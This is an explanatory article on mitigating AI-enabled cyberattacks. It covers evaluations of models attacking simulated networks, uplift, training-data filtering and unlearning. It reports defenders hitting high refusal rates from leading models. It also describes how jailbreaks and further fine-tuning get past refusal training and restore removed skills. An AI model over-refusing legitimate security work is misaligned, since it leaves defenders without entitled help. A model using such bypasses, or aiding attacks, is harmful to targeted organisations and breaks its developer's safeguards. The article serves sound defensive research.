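# Mitigations for AI-enabled cyber misuse, from training data to deployment monitoring

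## What cyber misuse of AI is, and what a mitigation has to reduce

Cyber misuse of AI is the use of an AI model to attack computer systems, such as by breaking into a company's network, stealing its data, or shutting down the machines that run a hospital or a power station. The models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from vast amounts of text and code, and recent ones can also write programs, run commands, read the results and continue working on a task for hours. As of 2026, the strongest can find flaws in software and turn them into working attacks, so their developers try to keep that ability from attackers without taking it away from defenders. A mitigation is any technical measure meant to reduce the harm from misuse. Some mitigations change what a model learns, others change how it responds to a request, and others govern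 who can use it and what happens when someone abuses it.

### The stages of an attack

An attack on a network follows a sequence of steps that security specialists call a kill chain. It begins with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines, software and people the target has. The attacker then needs a way in, which may be a deceived employee or a flaw in the software. A flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about (a zero-day) is especially useful because no fix exists. To use a flaw, the attacker needs an exploit, which is code that turns the flaw into control over a system. The first machine the attacker controls seldom holds what they want, so they move from machine to machine and from an ordinary user's rights to an administrator's. Only at the end do they steal data, lock it up for ransom or do damage. Throughout the attack, they have to avoid being noticed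 by the target's security staff.

Some of these steps slow attackers far more than others. In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, recommends that its members look for these bottlenecks and concentrate their mitigations there. The possible bottlenecks it lists include discovering zero-days, writing complex malware and getting from limited to full control of a system.

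Models now help along the whole attack chain, though unevenly. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular tested an OpenAI model on short exercises that each isolate one skill. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% both at attacking simulated networks and at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 94% and 85% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. At evasion it scored 52%, one point more than Sol. Alert defenders therefore still give a network some advantage against attackers.

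### What the strongest models can do

Many of the public measurements of AI models' cyber capabilities come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that uses two main kinds of test. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a small, self-contained system and retrieve hidden text. In a cyber range, it has to carry out a long attack on a whole simulated network without help. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The model also succeeded at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks 73% of the time, whereas no model could complete one before April 2025.

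AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The estimate is rough because it relies partly on experts' guesses at how long a task would take, and only six of the tasks last eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so the test cannot measure the limit of the model's ability.

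AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none, as AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), which also reports that a set-up error gave the model a head start and that no security team was watching. AISI's earlier ranges also lacked defenders, so models were not penalised for setting off alarms. Despite these serious limitations, AI's offensive capability is clearly increasing, and the NCSC takes the same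 view in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

The models named so far have closed weights. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Closed weights stay with the developer, and users reach the model only through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber ability by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

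In the same month AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers exploit writing as well as network attack:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits that give full freedom to run code, out of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 0 | 20 on average |
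| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. The weights of its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became public in November. AISI found in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the new model matches Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, on three new ranges.

For Zero Energy, and for the US models in the Kimi K3 comparison, the testers ran their tests with the developers' cyber mitigations switched off. Scores from such tests roughly measure how much a model could help an attacker without those mitigations, not how much of that help an attacker can get from the public version.

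### Uplift

Nor does a high score show how much an attacker gains. An attacker who could have done the same thing with a search engine and ready-made hacking software has gained nothing from the model. The measure that takes account of this is uplift, the attacker's success with the model minus the attacker's success with the other tools available:

uplift = P(success with the model and other tools) − P(success with the other tools alone)

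The same subtraction works for the number of targets hit and, with the sign reversed, for the hours and money an attack takes. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from CAISI's predecessor, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, calls this idea marginal risk and cautions that attackers may already have tools that suit them better than a model does.

A mitigation has to reduce uplift, which is the increase in attackers' success that comes from using the model. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker succeeds in 10% of attempts with other tools and in 40% with an unguarded model. The uplift is 30 percentage points. If mitigations bring the success rate with the model down to 20%, they have removed 20 of those 30 points. No mitigation on this model can reduce the first 10%, because the attacker doesn't need the model for it. Once a freely downloadable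 model can do the same work, it becomes one of the "other tools" and raises that baseline. The guarded model's uplift then shrinks towards zero, but the danger stays the same. To measure uplift directly, researchers have to run a controlled trial in which some people use the model and others use only existing resources.

Uplift depends a good deal on who the attacker is. A novice starts near zero, so uplift mostly means being able to mount a serious attack at all. An expert already succeeds fairly often and gains speed, more targets, or a flaw that would otherwise have taken months to find. Developers have mostly worried about the novice. The Frontier Model Forum found that the thresholds in their safety frameworks typically cover models that significantly help people with little expertise and models that carry out a whole attack by themselves. Most of the frameworks do not discuss highly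 skilled and well-funded groups, which may be able to do the greatest harm, though Microsoft's does at its highest level. Nobody has settled what "significantly" means, or how to weigh a small gain for thousands of novices against a large gain for one capable group.

Autonomy makes the user's skill matter less. If a model can take over a network unaided for $50, one person of modest ability can start many attacks at once. OpenAI reserves its highest cyber rating, Critical, for models that can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and execute new kinds of attack on such targets given only a stated goal. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower. Irregular's results suggest that Astra is somewhat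 less capable than the Critical level describes, since its successes in those tests did not extend to fully hardened targets. But a model's failure in a test is weak evidence that a patient attacker using it would also fail.

### Why cyber is harder to guard than biology or chemistry

Security skills are dual use, meaning they serve both attackers and defenders. A programmer who wants to repair a flaw has to find it first, and may need a working exploit to prove that it is serious. Students learn by breaking into practice systems, and companies pay testers to attack their networks. Most people who ask a model for this kind of help are defenders, developers or students, and an attacker's request can match theirs word for word. Training a model to refuse every question about software flaws could cut uplift sharply, but it would also deny help to these legitimate users.

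Some knowledge in biology and chemistry is also dual-use. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of pathogen research, which helps a model assist with vaccines but might also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help making a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can block a wide range of such requests while affecting few legitimate users. Someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and a place to work, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute pointed out that controls on materials may affect the real risk more than anything a developer does. A cyberattack, however, needs little more than a computer and a connection, and the model's answer can itself be the finished tool.

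Because most security requests are harmless, a screening system can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose that one request in a thousand comes from an attacker, and that the system catches 95% of harmful requests and wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. These figures are invented, and generous to the system. Out of 100,000 requests, it stops 95 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, or about 21 harmless requests for each harmful one. A stricter system catches more attackers but makes that ratio worse. Context such as who is asking and what system they are targeting can help, but a single message often contains neither.

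Mitigations already hinder defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models by August 2026. OpenAI responded with GPT-5.6-Cyber, a more permissive version for defenders it had vetted. Refusals can weaken security by keeping defenders from finding flaws, which then stay open to attackers.

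### Where the mitigations act

Since no single measure separates attackers from defenders well, developers layer several. The Frontier Model Forum sorts them into capability limitation, behavioural alignment, detection and intervention, access control, and support for the wider ecosystem, such as sharing information about threats. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 paper from the research institute GovAI, instead sorts them by level. It places data filtering and post-training techniques at the model level, monitoring and access control at the deployment level, and pre-deployment evaluations at the governance level. These evaluations inform the decision whether to release a model and under what conditions, but they don't stop attackers by themselves.

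The table lists the technical measures in the order they act. Ability is what the model can do, and willingness is what it will do when a user asks. Opportunity is what a particular user can get from the model, and detection is the developer's chance of noticing misuse.

| Stage | Mitigation | Class and level | What it changes | Does it survive release of the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of training data | Data filtering: removing offensive material before training | Capability limitation; model | Ability | Yes, unless someone trains the model on the missing material |
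| After the main training | Unlearning: making the model lose chosen skills | Capability limitation; model | Ability | In part; a little further training may restore the skill |
| Training of behaviour | Refusal training: teaching the model to decline or to answer only in safe terms | Behavioural alignment; model | Willingness | Poorly; often easy to reverse |
| Each request and answer | Classifiers: smaller AI systems that flag or block harmful content | Detection and intervention; deployment | Detection and opportunity | No |
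| Use over days or months | Offline monitoring of stored use, and closing of accounts | Detection and intervention; deployment | Detection, then opportunity | No |
| Admission of users | Vetting, trusted access (looser limits for checked users) and staged release | Access control; deployment | Opportunity | No |

The last column depends mostly on who runs the model. Classifiers, monitoring and vetting are part of the developer's service, so a person who has downloaded the weights can run the model without them. AISI stresses that this loss is permanent because the developer cannot recall the copies. Refusal training remains in the downloaded weights, but anyone who has them can train the model further and often remove the refusals with little effort.

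Data filtering looks more promising for open models, since users can't uncover a skill that the model never learned. The evidence is still thin, and some of it comes from another field. In October 2026, AISI found filtering effective in open-weight protein models but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning" (further training on a small, chosen set of data). In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum described methods that limit a model's cyber abilities as largely experimental. Developers rely more on measures they apply after deployment, which they give up when they release a model openly.

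## Removing offensive material from training data

Data filtering, the earliest mitigation, removes chosen material or tasks before a model trains on them, so that it never learns the skills they teach. In biology, filtering has worked fairly well in experiments. In cyber, the effect was much smaller in the most direct comparison so far, which comes from Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. The most likely reason is that a model learns much of hacking by learning to program.

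### How a filter works

The developer first has to define what to remove, and reasonable definitions can differ a lot. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested two filters for keeping biology out of a model. The weak filter deleted only articles classified as biology, while the strict one also deleted articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. In cyber, almost any definition would cover ready-made exploits, but it is much less clear whether the definition should cover a bug report that explains why a program crashes.

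The next step is to run a simple test, such as a keyword search, to clear documents plainly unrelated to the target material. This is needed because training collections contain hundreds of millions of documents or more, too many for a large model to examine closely. A stronger model then estimates how likely each remaining document is to belong to the target, and the developer deletes those that score above some threshold. A lower threshold catches more target material but also deletes more harmless text. The developer can replace the deleted documents with harmless ones on similar subjects to keep the amount and mix of training material steady.

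Finally, the developer trains one model on the cleaned data and another, otherwise identical, on the full data. Without the second model, nobody can tell whether the filter caused a low score on a hacking test or the model is weaker overall. Large models are expensive to train, which may be why few developers publish such comparisons.

A filter can remove individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads, instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Removing tokens reduced medical ability as much as removing whole documents did, and it harmed other abilities less. This might suit security, where a long, ordinary file often contains a few revealing lines, but Rathi and Radford did not test it there.

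### Where in training to filter

A developer can filter at three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a huge general collection. Mid-training continues this with a smaller selection of data, such as good code. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, so the developer removes tasks instead of documents.

Filtering data for the later stages of training is cheaper than filtering pretraining data because the developer can start from an existing pretrained model, but the model keeps whatever pretraining taught it. Reinforcement learning tasks are also easier to sort than web pages, since whoever builds a task usually knows which skill it should teach. But an ordinary debugging task can teach some of the same skills as a hacking task.

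Security material is closely mixed with ordinary programming. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a paper on training models for cyber work, classifies 38,519 of 428,000 changes to kernel code (the core of an operating system), or 9%, as fixes relevant to security. Deleting all of these fixes from the training data would also remove a good deal of expert programming, but keeping them would leave the model tens of thousands of examples of how software goes wrong.

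### The evidence from biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough public test of filtering. It targets knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a maker of biological weapons would need. It measures that knowledge with a public set of exam questions, excluding those a model could answer by guessing from the answer choices alone.

The low-compute screen used key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 papers on the subject. About 91% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need a closer look. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then classified the rest. Running it took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

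The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. One was trained on unfiltered data. The strong filter used only the keyword screen and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in pretraining and 9.36% in mid-training. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in mid-training it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, which reduced the share removed at that stage to 4.96%. In the harder form of the exam, where the model could not compare the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

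The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the missing subject. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) of this training on about 300 million tokens. Methods that developers apply after the main training failed more than ten times sooner. This is the best evidence that filtering can remain effective after a model's weights are released.

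O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that the resistance has limits. Each attempt took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power, and note that the dataset and tests they used had cost over $200,000 to make. Training material for cyber misuse is probably easier to get, because software projects routinely publish their flaws and fixes.

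*Deep Ignorance* did not test filtering of cyber material, but it hypothesizes that filtering removes precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, such as facts about a pathogen, and does little against general tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere, such as producing toxic text. Hacking doesn't fit neatly into either category because it requires both some precise knowledge and a general ability to reason about code.

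### What happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining. During that training, the model got steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although Moonshot had not set out to teach it hacking. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company traced the improvement to security content mixed into its general mid-training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

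To measure the effect, Moonshot compared the released model with a version trained the same way but without the filtering. *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of the test, which is internal and unpublished. The test uses real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It must then write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment, and retrieve a hidden string to prove that the exploit worked. It has up to three attempts, with no strict limit on time or output length.

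The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model 81.0%, and the earlier Kimi K3 33.3%. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7% on the same test. The filtering therefore moved Kimi from above this rival to below it.

The unfiltered version gained 57.2 percentage points over K3. Filtering removed 9.5 of those points, about a sixth, and the released model kept the other 47.7. The effect looks larger when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19.0%. But the remaining gain matters more to an attacker, because a model that solves four in five of these tasks is still a great deal of help.

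The test also seems small. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so it probably has 21 tasks or a multiple of that. If it has 21, the filter lowered the model's score by two tasks. The standard error of the difference would be about 11 points, so chance could easily explain that drop, but it is unlikely to explain the ten-task gain over K3. The results therefore establish the released model's strength much better than the size of the filter's effect.

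Repeated attempts shrink the gap further. Suppose that a model has the same chance *p* of solving any task in a single attempt, and that its attempts are independent, so that one failure does not make the next more likely. Its chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

P(*n*) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Working backwards from the scores after three attempts gives a *p* of about 54% for the unfiltered version and 43% for the released one. The other rows follow from those values:

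| Attempts | Unfiltered version | Released model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.4% | 42.5% | 11.9 |
| 3 (measured) | 90.5% | 81.0% | 9.5 |
| 6 | 99.1% | 96.4% | 2.7 |
| 9 | 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.6 |

On these assumptions, five attempts with the released model succeed more often than three with the unfiltered one, so the filter somewhat increases the number of attempts an exploit takes but prevents very few exploits. The assumptions favour the attacker, though, because real tasks differ in difficulty and a model that fails once may fail every time for the same reason. If the released model could never solve a task it had failed once, retrying would not narrow the gap at all. Retrying probably helps the released model, but less than the assumptions imply.

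Moonshot's result doesn't show how durable the loss of skill is. As Antipov pointed out, when the company announced the model, nobody knew how hard it would be to restore that skill through further training. The model also lost little skill, so there is not much to restore.

### Does hacking skill follow from coding skill?

Finding a flaw is similar to ordinary debugging, since both involve tracing what code does and looking for an input that its author did not expect. Turning the flaw into an exploit takes more specialised knowledge of how programs use memory and what protections surround them. If hacking skill does follow from coding skill, a model never trained on cyber tasks should still become good at finding flaws as it improves at programming, but lag somewhat at exploiting them.

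Anthropic's models roughly fit this pattern. When the company released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, it said it had intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the preceding Opus 4.8. In the announcement, which the software developer Willison quotes, Anthropic said that Opus 5 had still improved substantially and came close to Claude Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but remained well behind it at exploiting them.

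onyxdigital, in *It was in the system card*, gives the scores from a test in which each model had 250 trials at turning crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.8 succeeded 22 times, Opus 5 131 times and Mythos 5 221 times. From one Opus model to the next, then, the number of exploits rose sixfold without training on cyber tasks. The 36-point gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 may partly reflect the missing training, but Mythos 5 is also Anthropic's most capable system, so this is no substitute for training the same model twice.

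Even the strongest hacking models may owe much of their skill to general training. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview's cyber abilities, which it called "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (quoted in harshitrathod, 2026).

Keeping a model's cyber ability level while its other abilities improve may be more realistic than removing it. ITPro reported that Anthropic experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi judged the model better than Opus 4.6 overall and about equal to it in cyber.

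There are two other possible explanations for the small effect of Moonshot's filter. First, the filter may have missed some security material. If kernel fixes and similar material stayed in the data as general coding, the released model did train on security, and some of the apparent transfer from coding was direct training. Second, K3.1 Pro was built from K3, which had already finished pretraining, so the filter could not remove anything K3 had learned there. More reinforcement learning may then have taught the model to use that knowledge better.

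For the same reasons, the contrast with *Deep Ignorance* is only weak evidence that filtering works better for biology than for cyber. *Deep Ignorance* filtered data from the start of training, used models about 400 times smaller than Kimi and tested them with exam questions. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training and tested for working exploits. These differences, as well as the subject, could explain why filtering had a much larger effect in biology.

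Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, come closer to a fair comparison because they withheld cybersecurity and virology from the same models. They trained 800-million-parameter models on web text, code and scientific papers, with four subjects they could leave out, including research papers on cybersecurity. They measured how well a model predicts text on the missing subject and expressed the result as a compute ratio, the fraction of normal training after which an unfiltered model predicts that text equally well. A ratio of 1 means that filtering had no effect, and 0 means complete ignorance of the subject.

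A smaller experiment in the same paper shows how much a model can learn about a subject left out of its training data. The researchers trained models on simple children's stories and removed certain topics. When they removed stories about a deadline, the filtered model still reached a compute ratio of 0.65 on that topic. It had learned most of what it needed from the other stories, which share vocabulary and plots with the ones removed. Secure and insecure code have at least as much in common as these stories do.

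Filtering became more effective as models grew. Across models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, Roland and colleagues found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened on the subjects that had been filtered out and stayed small on the rest. Rathi and Radford saw the same trend in medicine, where filtering made their largest models learn the subject 7,000 times more slowly, measured in compute.

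These results are encouraging for filtering, but they may not carry over to exploits. Roland and colleagues left ordinary code in the training data, and predicting a research paper is a different skill from breaking into a program. A larger model may fall further behind at predicting papers it never read and still get better at hacking, because it learns more from the code. Moonshot's comparison used a far larger model and real exploits, and the effect was small. An experiment could settle this by filtering security material from the start of pretraining, keeping the general code, and testing the models on exploits.

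### The distillation conjecture

Kimi K3's training data may have been filtered by accident. The model was strong at general tasks, but in the AISI and CAISI tests it did not gain full control through any of the browser flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation, or training one model on the answers of another, as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's classifiers block requests for advanced offensive work, so a model distilled from Claude would be trained on plenty of good programming and very few exploits.

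If this is right, blocking harmful answers also keeps them out of imitators' training data. But the evidence is thin, because the distillation is only alleged and other explanations fit the test scores just as well. On the same browser test, which also gives credit for partial progress, K3 scored 32.2%, compared with 24.4% for GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, and 76.2% for the leading US models. K3 may have been some months behind the US models, as open models generally are.

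Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* found K3 strong on short, well-defined offensive tasks, including some in browser exploitation. The conjecture could still hold if Claude's classifiers let simpler requests through and blocked only the advanced ones.

K3.1 Pro's results suggest that any such gap is temporary. Its score on Moonshot's test rose from 33.3% to 81.0% after further training from which the company had removed security material. A model trained by imitation can only copy the answers it sees, whereas reinforcement learning lets it discover methods by trial and error. Even if missing examples held K3 back, general practice at hard coding tasks seems to have made up for most of them.

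### The cost to defenders

Effective filtering also makes a model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that security will depend on investment in offensive skill, but acknowledges that keeping such skill in responsible hands is a serious difficulty.

A strict filter would remove examples of software flaws that come with proof they can be triggered, which are useful to both attackers and defenders. *CyberForge* (2026) collected 1,034 such examples by planting flaws in real software projects and running the programs to confirm that each flaw worked. It then trained six pairings of a smaller model and a stronger teacher on records of work on these flaws. Scores on a benchmark of security tasks rose by 3.3 to 14.7 points, and all six pairings also improved on a test of repairing flaws in programming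 languages that the training had not covered.

Moonshot tried to limit the filter's harm to legitimate users by keeping general coding tasks, and it does not want to remove the model's hacking ability altogether. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the company's argument that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Measuring the filter's effect on these users would require the filtered and unfiltered versions' scores at finding and repairing flaws, alongside their exploit scores.

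Results from Opus 5 suggest that a developer can limit a model's offensive abilities while taking less away from defenders. Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, which is most of what someone checking their own code needs, but clearly worse at exploiting them. This only partly separates defensive from offensive use, because some defenders also need exploits, and Opus 5 still produced 131 working exploits in 250 trials, which is a lot.

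Developers can also train a model whose offensive knowledge they can switch off. Roland and colleagues add small modules to the network during pretraining and steer what the model learns from certain material, such as cybersecurity papers, mostly into one module. With that module removed, the model behaves much like one trained on filtered data, and in their tests it resisted a modest amount of retraining about as well. The developer can still offer the full model to trusted users. Training five versions this way takes about as much compute as training one, whereas filtering would need five separate runs. *Beyond Data Filtering* describes a related method that also copes better than filtering when some documents are mislabelled. Neither method solves the problem of transfer, since a module can only hold what the model learns from material that someone has labelled as security.

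### Facts supplied at the time of use

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage containing the answer. The filtered models did well when given the passage. Circuit breaking, an unlearning method that disrupts a trained model's handling of a chosen subject, made models worse at using the passages, so filtering and circuit breaking complement each other. None of the defences in the study withstood the strongest combined test.

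O'Brien and colleagues point out that the uplift may be small in such cases, because a person who can find the right passage could read it themselves. This argument is more persuasive for exam questions than for cyber misuse. An attacker who finds a public description of a flaw may still lack the skill or time to turn it into an exploit, and the model can do that work. Moonshot gave the model the source code and a hint in its test, and the filtered version still solved 81% of the tasks.

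A developer that keeps its weights closed can use the same property. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving sensitive knowledge out of the model and storing it in a separate database, which the model may consult only when working for a trusted user.

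## Removing hacking ability from a trained model

Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. A developer may use it when it is too late to filter the pretraining data, as it was when Moonshot built K3.1 Pro from the already pretrained Kimi K3. A model trained to refuse still has the ability to hack, and a jailbreak (a way of prompting that gets past a model's defences) can bring it out. If unlearning worked perfectly, it would remove that ability. Researchers have shown that unlearned models fail exams about hacking, but they have hardly tested whether such models can still carry out attacks.

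### A loss with two terms

Nobody can yet reliably find the weights that hold a skill and delete them. Instead, the developer trains the model further on two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Training adjusts the weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible, and in unlearning the loss has a term for each set:

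L = L_forget + α · L_retain

The forget term shrinks as the model gets worse at the forget set. The retain term stays small as long as the model's behavior on the retain set changes little. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. If α is too low, training damages the model generally, and if it is too high, the model keeps the skill.

Much later work builds on representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which Li, Pan and colleagues introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). RMU acts on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next as the model reads. Its two terms are:

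L_forget = E[ (1/N) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖² ], over texts in the forget set

L_retain = E[ (1/N) Σₜ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖² ], over texts in the retain set

- E is the average over the texts in the set, and Σₜ adds up the N tokens *t* of one text.
- M_updated(t) is the list of activations at one chosen layer when the model in training reads token *t*.
- M_frozen(t) is the same list in an untouched copy of the original model.
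- u is a random direction, a list of numbers with total length 1, which stays fixed throughout training.
- c is a number that sets how far along that direction to push the activations.
- ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists.

Suppose a layer has only two activations, rather than the thousands in a real model. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and c be 10, so that the target c·u is (6, 8). If a sentence about exploits produces the activations (1, −2), its squared distance from the target is 5² + 10² = 125. Training lowers this distance by moving the activations towards (6, 8), and does the same for every other sentence in the forget set, so the later layers receive much the same meaningless signal whatever the text was about. The signal is also unusually large, and Li and colleagues found that this makes it hard for later layers to process. The retain term penalises any change to the activations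 on ordinary text.

Later variants change the target. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes *Adaptive RMU*, which replaces the fixed c with a multiple of the original activations' size. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. The resulting models did better on a test of truthful answers and still unlearned the hazardous material. RMU therefore seems to redirect how the model handles a subject rather than erase what it knows.

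### The WMDP exam

Li and colleagues developed RMU alongside a test for it, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). WMDP consists of four-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. The initial release had 4,157 questions, and the version published at the machine learning conference ICML had 3,668. Of the 2,225 cybersecurity questions in the initial release, nearly two thirds covered finding flaws and preparing exploits, for instance by reading low-level code or analyzing network traffic, and only 21 covered reconnaissance.

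The team built the cyber forget set from documents on the code-sharing site GitHub, keeping the passages most relevant to the exam's topics. The retain set was made up of Wikipedia articles. The team had also gathered harmless computing texts for the retain set, but RMU worked better when the two sets had little in common, because training on a similar retain set could restore the lost knowledge.

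The table gives the percentage of correct answers on WMDP's cyber questions and on MMLU, a broad exam of academic subjects. Random guessing would score 25% on both.

| Model | WMDP-cyber before RMU | After | MMLU before RMU | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 44.0 | 28.2 | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 49.7 | 29.0 | 72.6 | 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 52.0 | 30.8 | 68.2 | 67.1 |

RMU removed about four fifths of each model's advantage over guessing and lowered MMLU scores by one or two points. Older methods did much worse on Zephyr, the only model on which the team compared them. The one that lowered the cyber score most brought it down to 35.0%, but it also lowered the MMLU score by more than 17 points.

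Zephyr kept its knowledge of college computer science, but its score on MMLU's computer security questions fell sharply, a more serious loss than the MMLU average shows. Those questions test ordinary knowledge that defenders need, and Wikipedia articles on general subjects did little to protect it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) attributes the loss to such methods disturbing all of the model's internal features alike, although harmful and harmless knowledge share many of them.

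A newer method may be more precise. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) turned the WMDP cyber texts into questions and answers, then trained a model to answer the offensive questions badly and general computing questions well. Scores on the offensive questions fell greatly, with little loss on MMLU or the harmless computing questions. This is better news for defenders than the original result, though it still comes from exam questions.

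Li and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was still there but hidden. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to pick out the right answers. The probes did only slightly better than guessing at every layer. In a separate test of an early form of the method on Yi-34B, an automated attack got an answer from the original model in fewer than 50 steps but got gibberish from the unlearned model after 2,500 steps. That test used only one biology question and one cyber question, so it is much weaker evidence than the probe results.

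### Exams and working exploits

WMDP was a reasonable test for 2024 chatbots, which mostly gave information to a person who did the work. Even then, Li and colleagues cautioned that a model with a high score might lack the reasoning to use its knowledge. The models in the table got about half the cyber questions right a year before any model could complete one of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

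A low score is harder to interpret now that models work as agents, running commands and reading the results. An agent that no longer produces correct instructions for a tool can look them up in the manual, and if its exploit fails, it can examine the crash and try again. But an attack takes many steps, and a small loss of skill at each one could make the whole attack fail.

The effect of unlearning on attacks depends partly on whether the agent can retry failed steps, which an exam score can't show. In an example with invented figures, a model that succeeds at each step of a ten-step attack 95% of the time completes the attack in 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of attempts. If unlearning lowers the success rate per step to 85%, the model completes only 20%. If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the completion rates become 98% and 80%. Unlearning therefore removes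 two thirds of the successful attacks without retries, but less than a fifth with them.

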